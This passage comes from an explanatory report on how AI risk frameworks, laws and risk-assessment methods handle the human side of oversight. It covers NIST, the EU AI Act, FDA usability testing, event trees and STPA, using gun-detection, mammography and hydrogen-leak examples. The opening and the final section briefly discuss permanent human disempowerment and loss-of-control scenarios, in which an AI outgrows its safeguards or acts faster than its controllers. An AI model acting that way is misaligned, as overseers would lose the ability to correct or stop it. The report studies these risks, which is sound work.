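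Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower danger that doesn't require a rogue agent. People hand over more and more important decisions and gradually lose the ability to make them, until they have no realistic way to take those decisions back. They call this outcome permanent human disempowerment and don't estimate how likely it is. Delegation alone does not lead to it, since people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement.

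A screening service could face the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. If it let AI read every mammogram and stopped training radiologists, it would still have the right to switch the AI off, but would have nobody to take over the reading. Keeping a radiologist in the decision might not prevent this, because people who always work with an AI can lose skills too. To be able to stop using the AI, the service would need its radiologists to read some mammograms regularly without it.

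## How do risk frameworks and laws deal with the human part?

Frameworks and laws on AI risk can push a screening service to pay to keep its radiologists in practice, or a school to find time to train its guards. Most of them cover the risk that people misread AI outputs, but they mainly call for procedures, training and documents. Few call for evidence that operators can interpret an output correctly.

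### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature" and attributes their risks partly to who operates them, how, and in what social context. The framework is voluntary and intended for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

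NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation *governs* by assigning responsibilities, training people and building a culture that takes risk seriously. It *maps* by working out where the AI system will operate, who will use it and what could go wrong. It then *measures* those risks by testing and monitoring, and *manages* them by deciding which to reduce and how. For the school's gun-detection camera, governing would include naming who calls the police, mapping would include noticing that the guard also has to answer the door, and measuring would include counting the real alerts that the guard dismisses. Managing might mean moving the screen or hiring a second guard.

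Several of the outcomes under these functions concern people directly. An organisation should define who oversees the AI system, and record the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use its output. It should also define, assess and document how operators become proficient with the system.

NIST mostly asks for such documents as evidence. It also asks organisations to test AI systems in conditions similar to real use, and to track metrics for "human-AI configurations", meaning particular ways of combining people and AI. But it sets no pass mark, because each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. A school could find that its guard dismissed half of all real alerts, record this as tolerable and still claim to have followed the framework.

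An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* treats human-AI interaction mostly as a subject for further research. It warns that people interpret the same output in different ways, and that in perceptual tasks an AI system can amplify human biases, leading to worse decisions than the person or the system would make alone. Judging whether a blurred object is a gun is one such task. The appendix also suggests that data on how often, and why, people overrule AI outputs "may be useful to collect and analyze". This recommendation should be stronger, because a school that kept such data and later checked who had been right could measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

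NIST sponsored a series of National Academies workshops to examine the human and organisational side in more detail. UVA School of Data Science's *Charting a safer path for AI* reports that one of the 40 speakers, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called for clearer guidance on when users should override AI recommendations. Another, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University, described students in an AI-based surgical training exercise who avoided mistakes because they feared the system would record them, not because they had learned more. This is a reason to be careful when collecting data on overrides, since a guard who expects a reprimand for each wrong override may stop overriding the system.

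In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revision as in progress. The change could affect human oversight, even though those topics have little to do with misread alerts. The framework lists the outcome on defining who oversees an AI system under its workforce diversity heading, so anyone who deleted that heading would have to move the outcome to keep it.

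### The European law

The EU AI Act is binding and places duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers. The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components in certain regulated products or systems for uses the Act lists, such as identifying people from their faces at a distance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, including the changes EU lawmakers made in July 2026.

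The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life, including the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training the deployer's staff are likely to have. However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. It covers a confusing phone alert, which the provider can redesign, but probably not a school leaving its screen unattended, unless a design change, such as an alarm that sounds until somebody responds, would reasonably solve the problem.

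The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where applicable, give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. A guard could not work out from accuracy figures alone what share of alerts are real, so good instructions would include a worked example with a realistic base rate, though the Act does not specifically require one.

Human oversight has an article of its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

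- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

This list mentions over-reliance by name, but the Act has no term for under-reliance, which was the mistake many people made in the experiments described earlier. A warning about automation bias might have led the radiologists who discounted CheXpert's predictions to give them even less weight. The duty to enable correct interpretation could cover both mistakes if regulators read it that way.

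Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The security analysts in Microsoft's trial knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still missed many of the attacks it appeared to have cleared. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the way the Act divides responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer controls the operator's workload, available time and penalties for mistakes.

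Deployers have duties too, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Authority matters as well as competence. OceanGate's directors, for example, were competent to judge its first hull but lost their jobs after objecting to it.

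The strictest rule on human judgement concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system matches people against a database without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate, although a wrong match is particularly dangerous when it can lead to an arrest.

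The Act demands more evidence about the AI system than about the people using it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. But the articles on testing and oversight do not expressly require testing with the people who will read the output, and testing in real-world conditions is optional. A provider could therefore document a good model and a sensible-looking screen without measuring how often operators misunderstand the output. Technical standards now in preparation could close this gap.

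### What applies now

The Act also includes a duty of AI literacy that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small ones.

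EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European network of digital rights groups, lists AI literacy among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens. That description is fair because the old duty concerned what staff knew, although nobody had defined a sufficient level of knowledge. An organisation can meet the new duty by making an effort, even if its staff learn little.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities that they depend on were not ready:

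| Rule | Date it takes effect |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, in its weaker form | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products under existing EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and deployers' duties do not yet bind anyone, and many older systems will remain exempt for longer. A provider that has put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but a private company could still be using an exempt model after that.

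Under this exemption, a provider that learns operators are misreading its alerts might hesitate to redesign the screen, because the redesign could count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

### Standards, power plants and medical devices

International standards focus more on the organisation than on the individual AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, whether it develops AI systems or only uses them. The organisation has to work out what skills its staff need, make sure they have them and keep evidence of this. It also has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Independent auditors can certify that the organisation's management system meets the standard. This shows that the organisation has a process for finding problems, but not that any particular camera and guard work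 well together.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives advice on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO's general risk management guidance, whose principles include human and cultural factors. Organisations cannot obtain a certificate for it, and it does not require them to provide evidence.

In December 2025, CISA issued guidance on AI in operational technology with Australian and other agencies. It is also voluntary, but it is much more specific about people. It warns about false alarms and over-reliance, and advises infrastructure operators to understand AI before adopting it, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It advises against letting large language models make safety decisions, and recommends that staff preserve their manual skills so that they can run the plant if the AI system fails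 or they have to switch it off. Few other instruments call on organisations to maintain the ability to operate without AI.

Medical regulators come closest to requiring evidence that people can use a product correctly. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on human factors, or how people's abilities and limits affect their use of a medical device. It covers AI only when the AI is part of such a device. The manufacturer first identifies the *critical tasks*, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all, and which might include reading an alert. It should then try to remove the danger by changing the design. If it cannot, it should add protective features, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain.

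Next, the manufacturer tests the finished device in realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct user group, such as nurses or patients at home. It watches for mistakes on the critical tasks and asks participants what went wrong. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA reviews the test results for many devices when deciding whether to allow them on the market.

A test of this size will find common mistakes but not rare ones. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79 per cent. If one user in 100 makes it, the chance is only 14 per cent. Participants also know they are being tested, and they may see more alarms in an hour than they normally would in a month. The breast-screening radiologists described earlier missed far fewer cancers in a test session than in their normal work. A usability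 test can therefore show that people can read an alert correctly when they are paying attention, but a hospital would need to monitor real use to find out whether they still do after a thousand false alarms.

### Why frontier developers look at the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centre on dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The companies test their models for these capabilities and aim to apply stronger safeguards as the models become more capable. These safeguards may include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and protecting its weights from theft.

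These frameworks deal with people and institutions, but mainly those inside the company. They set out who reviews the test results and who decides on a release. The evidence is largely about what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. The frameworks generally don't cover whether a nurse or a guard will understand the model's answer.

OpenAI explained this narrow focus in the April 2025 version of its framework. The company tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. By "severe" it means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A misread alert is plausible and measurable, but people were misreading alerts long before AI, and each mistake usually harms only a few people. Under these criteria, OpenAI could leave misread alerts to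 others without denying that they matter.

Focusing on the model before release is also practical, because a developer can test its model but cannot visit every hospital and school that will use it. After publishing a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. The EU AI Act reflects some of this reasoning by placing separate duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks".

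The focus on capabilities leaves a gap even within the companies. OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account depended on a referral threshold and the managers who applied it, not on a new capability in ChatGPT. Testing the model's knowledge of biology or hacking could not have shown whether that threshold was right.

### Can hazards fall without harm falling?

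An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that many AI governance frameworks share a deeper fault in letting each organisation work on its own part. A model developer reduces the hazards in its model, and a deployer reduces those in its system. But losses come largely from interactions between the parts, and nobody is responsible for checking whether these separate improvements reduce harm overall. The essay recommends starting with a harm to prevent, then looking for the places in the whole system where intervention would do most good.

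The essay illustrates the point with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in the southern United States in 2005. Afterwards, attention focused on the broken levees, and the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay also attributes the deaths to weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure, which better levees do not repair. The example shows well how several causes combine, but it is weaker evidence for the argument about harm, because the essay does not show that the new defences failed to make people safer.

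Suppose that, in the school example, the camera's supplier lowers the alert threshold to avoid missing a gun. The school then sends every alert to more people because it worries that nobody will see it, and the police send armed officers as soon as anyone calls because they worry about arriving late. Each organisation has reduced a hazard in its own part of the system, but together they have caused more false alerts, sent them to more people who might act on them by mistake, and left less time to correct a mistake before officers reach a pupil.

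The essay's other main criticism is that frameworks leave the work to developers and deployers. Companies know their own products, but they are not independent and often lack expertise in the harm itself. Their routines can also filter out information that regulators want them to notice. Even under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and outside assessment is mainly for AI in certain regulated products. The essay proposes that companies involve outside experts and the people affected in deciding where to intervene, and sometimes in carrying out the work.

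Other scholars reply that relying on companies is the only realistic approach, because companies have the knowledge and resources and governments do not. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay agrees that companies' expertise is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient. The disagreement is harder to resolve for deployers than for large developers, because a deployer such as a head teacher is unlikely to have time to map a socio-technical system or convene a panel of experts. The essay suggests shared infrastructure for small businesses and governments. Under such an arrangement, one public body could study gun-detection cameras for every school.

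Some frameworks avoid the faults that the essay describes. The essay praises rules for US federal agencies, which the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration revised and reissued, because they apply to a particular use of AI, including the people and organisation around it. It also approves of NIST's broad framework, but finds that NIST's later work has focused on technical guidance and model testing. A framework can define risk in socio-technical terms and still lead to mostly technical work, since engineers already have methods for testing models.

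### The case for acting once

Supporters of model-level measures reply, with good reason, that a fix to a model reaches every later use at once, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Without such a fix, thousands of deployers, many of them small, would each have to notice the problem and respond properly. Requiring risk assessments also won't stop people who want to misuse a model, because such people won't do the assessments.

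The case for changing the model is most convincing where an output or capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The essay cites research suggesting that developers can remove a model's ability to produce some child sexual abuse material, and that careful choice of training data can be highly effective against certain harms from models with public weights. It also notes that malicious users can get around many safeguards or switch to a model without them. This limits the benefit of fixing a model once, because the fix covers only the models whose developers apply it.

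But a supplier can also make a single change outside the model. The supplier of a gun-detection system could, as suggested earlier, make every cancellation replace the original picture. One update would bring that change to every school and directly improve the human part without altering the model. The argument for acting once therefore supports giving suppliers more responsibility for models, and also for interfaces, default settings and notification lists. It is a weaker argument for leaving those last three out of a safety framework.

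Some problems have to be solved locally, because a supplier cannot know whether a guard is also answering the door, or whether the police in one district respond to a possible gun by making a phone call or by sending eight cars.

### Testing two instruments on Kenwood

The principal at Kenwood High School had apparently received no individual training on the alerts, and overlooked a cancellation on a phone. NIST's framework is voluntary and the EU AI Act does not apply to a school in Maryland, so neither bound the school. But we can check which of their clauses would have called for the missing training or a visible cancellation.

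| Instrument | Closest clause on training | Closest clause on the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Define, assess and document operators' proficiency | Document how people will use and oversee the output |
| EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Assign oversight to trained people | Enable overseers to interpret the output correctly |
| EU AI Act, if it is not | Support the AI literacy of staff | None |

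NIST's framework does better on training. A school district that followed it would have had to assess and document operators' proficiency. Whether this would have helped depends on who counts as an operator. Principals received alerts only for their information, so the district might have trained only the safety officials, even though the mistake was the principal's and not theirs.

The NIST framework is too general to address the cancelled alert. The district already had a written procedure for how people should use an alert, and its safety staff followed it. The district also needed a way to tell everyone who had received the alert that it had been cancelled. NIST recommends clear lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing risk, but not for telling a principal that an alarm is over. A test in realistic conditions, which the framework also recommends, would have been more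 useful if it had included a principal receiving alerts by phone.

The EU AI Act has firmer clauses, but they might not apply to gun-detection cameras. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude cameras that only detect a person's presence from remote biometric identification, because they do not identify anyone. The same reasoning would exclude a camera that looks for guns and not faces. The Act also lists AI systems for dispatching emergency services, which could arguably include gun detection. But Omnilert would have a good counterargument, because its alerts went to officials who then decided whether to call the police. Oddly, the Act could therefore require two people to confirm each match from a camera that recognises pupils' faces, but nobody to confirm a gun alert that might bring armed police to the same pupils.

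If regulators classified the system as high-risk, the duty to enable correct interpretation would come closest to requiring the system to show clearly that an alert had been cancelled. The supplier could object that this duty protects "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and that the district had assigned oversight to its safety officials, who saw the alert and reversed it as the Act provides. The clause lets overseers reverse an output, but it does not expressly require the system to tell everyone else. The requirement for competence, training and authority likewise applies to overseers. The weaker duty to support AI literacy would cover the principal, and the district might have met it with the few meetings that investigators found.

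The FDA's approach to medical devices would have been more likely to catch the problem, although it does not apply to school cameras. The supplier would first have had to ask who receives an alert and what each of them could do wrong. It would then have sent an alert to the phones of 15 principals, cancelled it a minute later and counted how many still reported a gun. If even one principal in five overlooked the cancellation, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one in the test would overlook it.

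## Can the human part be built into a risk assessment?

A trial with 15 principals could show that some of them overlook a cancelled alert, but somebody would still have to judge how much danger this adds. Analysts do this in a risk assessment, where they work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. To include people, they can add a term to a risk formula, make the operator's decision a step in a diagram of possible accidents, or study the operator as one of the controllers that keep the system safe. Flehmig and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual formulas neglect people, and tested their remedy on an AI system that warns of hydrogen leaks while a ship is refuelling.

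### The hydrogen example

Hydrogen has no colour or smell, and it can burn in air at any concentration between 4 per cent (its *lower flammability limit*) and 75 per cent. If a leak in an enclosed space on the ship reaches the lower limit, an emergency shutdown system that does not use AI automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps. Because a shutdown is costly and is the last barrier before a possible catastrophe, operators would rather act earlier, by slowing the flow of fuel or turning on ventilation or sprinklers.

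Ordinary sensors show operators only the current hydrogen concentration. In the 2025 example, an AI system predicts whether the hydrogen will exceed the limit within 200 seconds. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe a more detailed system that estimates the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, then forecasts how the hydrogen will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. They trained and tested it on 32 experiments and simulations of leaks in a 5.8-metre channel, not on a ship or with operators.

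### Risk as a formula

The classic definition of risk, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, is a list of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Each triplet contains a scenario (s), its likelihood (f) and its consequences (c). One for the ship might be "the hydrogen reaches 4 per cent and the shutdown fails", "once in 100,000 refuellings" and "an explosion that could kill anyone nearby". A list of triplets usefully keeps a rare disaster separate from a common nuisance. An analyst can add a scenario in which the operator ignores a correct warning, but the definition includes no reminder to do so.

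Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety gives a formula with more terms:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum covers every hazardous event h, and P(h) is the event's probability. In an invented example, leaking hydrogen ignites once in 10,000 refuellings. Ten people work in the area (severity), a fifth of them are usually close enough to be hurt (exposure), and half of those would be injured (vulnerability). The risk is then 0.0001 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one injury per 10,000 refuellings. Keeping half of the exposed workers away during refuelling would halve the risk.

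This formula accounts for where people are and how well protected they are. It has no separate term for an operator who disbelieves a forecast, so an analyst has to include that possibility in P(h), and readers may not notice whether the analyst did.

### A multiplier for how well people and machines fit

Flehmig and colleagues propose a visible term for it:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA, or socio-technical alignment, is their measure of how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together. Its value is above 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means a good fit reduces the risk, 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means a poor fit increases it. An assessor would combine a technical score (whether the system makes its task and limits clear), a human score (whether operators are competent, knowledgeable and trusting) and an organisational score (whether the safety culture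 and training are good). The result can fall below 1 only if all three are good.

Flehmig's team compares two designs for the hydrogen system in a case study. The safeguarded design adds a component that monitors the AI and another that checks the incoming data. On the traditional view, these additions reduce risk because the AI misses fewer leaks, but the team argues that they also complicate the operators' work. Operators may not understand the monitor's messages or know what to do when the monitor, the AI and their own experience conflict. The additions could therefore raise the overall risk.

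This is a good warning, but the case study is entirely qualitative. It does not calculate a value of STA for either design or determine which is safer, and its authors say it falls short of a formal validation.

STA would be hard to calculate. The paper suggests combining measurements with qualitative judgements but gives no rule for turning them into a number or for weighting the three scores. Two assessors could interview the same operators and arrive at 0.8 and 1.4. Trust is especially hard to score because too much of it leads to over-reliance.

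It is also unclear what the multiplier applies to. In the paper, the multiplication sign "indicates interaction", but a scenario is a description and cannot be doubled. Doubling the scenario's likelihood works for rare accidents, but it would turn a 60 per cent chance into 120 per cent, which is impossible.

Assessors who use the multiplier can count the same mistake twice. The case study's diagram of possible accidents already includes a step at which the operator acts or fails to act, and according to the paper, the factors behind STA influence that step. Suppose assessors observe that poorly trained operators dismiss 10 per cent of correct forecasts. That rate already reflects the poor training, so if the assessors also set STA at 1.5 because training is poor, they count its effect twice. They could avoid this by using the dismissal rate of ideal operators in the diagram and correcting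 it afterwards, but using the real rate would be simpler.

The paper gives no reason for the upper limit of 2. This limit implies that the worst possible organisation can only double the risk, while an excellent one can reduce it almost to nothing.

Flehmig's team concedes that the traditional formula can include socio-technical factors implicitly, but worries that analysts will then neglect them. That is a fair argument for making assessors answer questions about training, displays and safety culture, but it does not require them to turn the answers into a single number. The team's 2026 paper on the more detailed hydrogen system does not use the multiplier.

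### Adding the operator to an event tree

The diagram in the case study is an *event tree*. It starts with an event such as a leak and branches according to whether each later safeguard or human action succeeds. A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Both trees can include operators' actions, so engineers had a way to include people in risk assessments long before AI.

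Here is a small event tree with invented numbers for 1,000 leaks, each of which will reach the flammability limit unless somebody acts. The AI predicts 90 per cent of them in time. The operator acts at once on 70 per cent of these predictions, hesitates over 20 per cent and dismisses 10 per cent. Acting at once always works, and acting after hesitation works half the time. For simplicity, nobody notices a leak that the AI misses.

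| Branch | Leaks | Leaks that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI predicts, operator acts at once | 630 | 0 |
| AI predicts, operator hesitates | 180 | 90 |
| AI predicts, operator dismisses the forecast | 90 | 90 |
| AI misses the leak | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **280** |

If the emergency shutdown fails 1 time in 100, 2.8 of the 280 leaks continue uncontrolled. The other 277 or so end in a shutdown, so in this example the operator's mistakes mostly cost money. They would lead to deaths more often if the shutdown were less reliable.

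The tree distinguishes hesitation from dismissal, unlike the chain calculation for the school camera, and it includes a safeguard that can still work after the operator has failed. It can also reproduce the warning in Flehmig's case study. Suppose the extra monitoring raises the AI's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent, but its messages confuse operators, who act at once on only 60 per cent of correct forecasts and dismiss 20 per cent. The number of leaks that reach the limit then rises from 280 to 335. An analyst can therefore show, without using a multiplier, that a technical safeguard might backfire, and can see which step is responsible.

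The same tree gives reason to doubt the range of 0 to 2. If the organisation were so bad that operators ignored every forecast, all 1,000 leaks would reach the limit and ten would continue uncontrolled, about 3.6 times as many as before. With perfect operators, one leak would still continue uncontrolled because the AI misses some, so the risk could not fall below about 36 per cent of its original level. A badly run company might also neglect its shutdown valves. If the valves failed 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, the risk would be five times as high even if the operators were no worse.

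As in the school calculation, one fault can affect several steps at once. In the 2026 design, the AI receives copies of the readings from the shutdown system's own sensors. The AI cannot interfere with the shutdown, but faulty sensors could make both fail. Suppose sensor faults cause ten of the AI's 100 misses and also prevent the shutdown in those ten cases. Uncontrolled leaks would then rise from 2.8 to 12.7. A design with many sensors would reduce this danger.

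The size of the leak matters too. Flehmig and colleagues found that their system severely underestimated leaks of more than one gram per second, which were rare in its training data. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 leaks are small, and the AI predicts 850 of those but only 50 of the 100 large ones. Its overall success rate is still 90 per cent, but it misses half of the leaks likely to be most dangerous. Separate trees for small and large leaks would show this.

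Operators' behaviour also changes as they gain experience with a system, but a branch in the tree has a fixed probability. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes such a change in an invented air traffic control system. An AI recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule, but its recommendation takes the controller too long to understand. After this has happened several times, the controller may start to ignore the AI's advice, or accept it without understanding it. An analyst would therefore need different probabilities for the first week and the sixth month.

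### Where would the probabilities come from?

Engineers use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often people will make a particular mistake. They usually start with a basic error rate for a type of task, such as reading a dial or choosing the right switch, and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure, a poor display or lack of practice. The rates come from operating records, simulator exercises and, where data are scarce, expert judgement. Some industries have their own versions. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025), for instance, cites a version of the CREAM method adapted for marine engineering.

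Human reliability analysis often uses multipliers to adjust its estimates, so Flehmig's proposal has a precedent. But those multipliers apply to one person's chance of making one mistake, and researchers can check the result by watching people do the task. Nobody can check a multiplier for the entire risk in that way.

Human error rates from older equipment are a poor guide to new AI tools. The main error with a dial is misreading it, but an operator can read a forecast correctly and still not believe it. Whether operators believe it depends on what happens to people who stop a refuelling unnecessarily, as well as on how often the system has been wrong and how it displays uncertainty, both of which a software update can change overnight.

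Results from other AI tools vary too much to fill the gap. In the experiments described earlier, security analysts rejected 14 per cent of an AI's correct "safe" verdicts, while people judging used-car prices rejected about a third of an AI's correct advice. Neither group had to decide within minutes how to respond to a gas leak. Hydrogen refuelling for ships is also too new to have much operating history.

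The AI's own error rate is a different problem. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods from hardware safety, including fault trees, do not suit AI because those methods assume that failures are random. A valve may fail at an unpredictable moment, but engineers can measure how often valves of that type fail. Software fails systematically, meaning the cause remains until somebody changes the design. The hydrogen system's trouble with large leaks is an example. A terminal with old, high-pressure equipment might have many large leaks, and its managers could learn little from a test channel's average about how many the AI would miss.

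Jackson and colleagues add that classical methods require analysts to specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. This is particularly hard for large language models, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that hide the error. A hydrogen forecaster has one task and one kind of output, so an event tree suits it much better than it would suit a chatbot.

Analysts can show how uncertain their numbers are by using ranges. Jackson's team describes one method for AI that places risks in broad bands and requires assessors to document their assumptions. For the hydrogen system, assessors would state that nobody has yet measured the dismissal rate and show the results for rates of 2 per cent and 40 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the number of uncontrolled leaks would range from 2.1 to 5.5 per 1,000. If 5.5 were unacceptable at the terminal, there would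 be good reason to pay for a trial with operators.

### Finding hazards without probabilities

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the safety engineering method introduced earlier, does not need error rates, which are scarce, because it treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, which may be people or machines, use feedback about a process's state to try to keep it within safe limits. The analyst looks for ways their actions could become unsafe, even if nothing has broken. The 2026 hydrogen paper presents STPA as a technique for designing such systems and includes a diagram of the controls, but it does not list unsafe actions. An analysis of its design could go as follows.

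The analyst begins with the losses. People could die or be injured, an explosion could damage the ship or the terminal, and a shutdown could interrupt the refuelling. The main hazard is that hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration in the enclosed space.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which covers who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
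|---|---|---|
| Terminal managers | Operators' training, procedures and workload | Shift reports, records of delays |
| Operator | Fuel flow, ventilation, sprinklers, manual shutdown | Sensor readings, cameras, AI forecasts, messages from the AI monitor |
| Automatic shutdown system | Valves and pumps | Sensor readings |

The AI is not in the first column because it only advises. It affects the process by giving the operator feedback. The managers are included because their decisions determine how the operator responds, although the paper's diagram shows only the technical system and the control room.

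The analyst then takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) summarises the possibilities: a controller may act when it should not, fail to act when it should, act too early or too late, or act for the wrong length of time. For ventilation, this might give:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The operator does not start the ventilation while hydrogen is rising towards 4 per cent |
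| Taken when unsafe | The operator starts fans that blow hydrogen towards people at work |
| Too late | The operator starts the ventilation only after hydrogen has reached 4 per cent |
| Stopped too soon | The operator turns the ventilation off while the leak continues |

Last, the analyst writes causal scenarios that explain what could lead to each unsafe action. For human operators, the mammography paper lists missing or unclear feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves, and faulty procedures or instructions as possible causes. Each can contribute to an operator's failure to act on a correct prediction.

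Suppose the sensors show 1 per cent hydrogen and the AI correctly forecasts 5 per cent in three minutes. The operator has seen a dozen such forecasts and started the ventilation each time, and the hydrogen has never risen above 2 per cent. The ventilation may have prevented some of the predicted rises, but the sensors cannot show what would have happened without it. The operator concludes that the AI's forecasts are too high.

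The screen also shows a wide band of uncertainty around the forecast. In the tests, the band meant to contain 95 per cent of readings was almost 13 percentage points wide on average, more than three times the flammability limit. The band around a forecast of 5 per cent could therefore run from a harmless concentration to a very dangerous one. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to treat high uncertainty as a reason to act, but this operator takes it to mean that the forecast is unreliable and waits for the sensors.

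Finally, the terminal's procedure requires a written explanation for every delay, and the operator knows that the automatic shutdown will activate if necessary. The hydrogen reaches 4 per cent and the shutdown stops the refuelling. If a valve sticks, there may be an explosion.

The AI, the screen and the sensors all worked as designed. An event tree would record the episode as one dismissed forecast. Based on the STPA scenario, the terminal could use training to teach operators that a successful response makes a correct forecast look wrong, replace the band with a plain instruction to ventilate, and stop asking operators to explain why they acted on a forecast.

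Changing the display needs care, because bands this wide could lead to a different mistake. In the tests, the 95 per cent band contained 99 per cent of readings, so it was wider than necessary. Flehmig's team prefers this to false confidence, which is reasonable for a single leak. But if operators ventilate every time the band includes 4 per cent, they may do so for many harmless leaks and come to regard the forecasts as a nuisance.

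STPA does not show how likely each scenario is. An analyst could produce dozens of plausible scenarios for one control room and have no way to tell which ones the terminal should spend money on. The results also depend on who does the analysis. A team of software engineers might never think of the written explanations, while an experienced operator would probably mention them early on.

Researchers have recently started applying STPA to the most advanced AI models as well. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers a hazard in which a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. It derives a requirement that the developer's system detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. This assigns a duty to the organisation as well as the model, but somebody still has to find a way to measure whether the safeguards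 are adequate. An AI may also act much faster than the people controlling it, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, so a correct order to stop could arrive too late.

### Evaluation in layers

An evaluation can supply some of the evidence that these analyses lack if it covers more than the model. Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed three layers of evaluation in 2023. *Capability* covers what the AI system can do, *human interaction* covers how people use and respond to it, and *systemic impact* covers its wider effects on organisations, society, the economy and the environment. La Malfa and colleagues adopted the layers for their 2026 work on workplace agents, and stress that each layer can affect the others and that they are not stages to complete in order.

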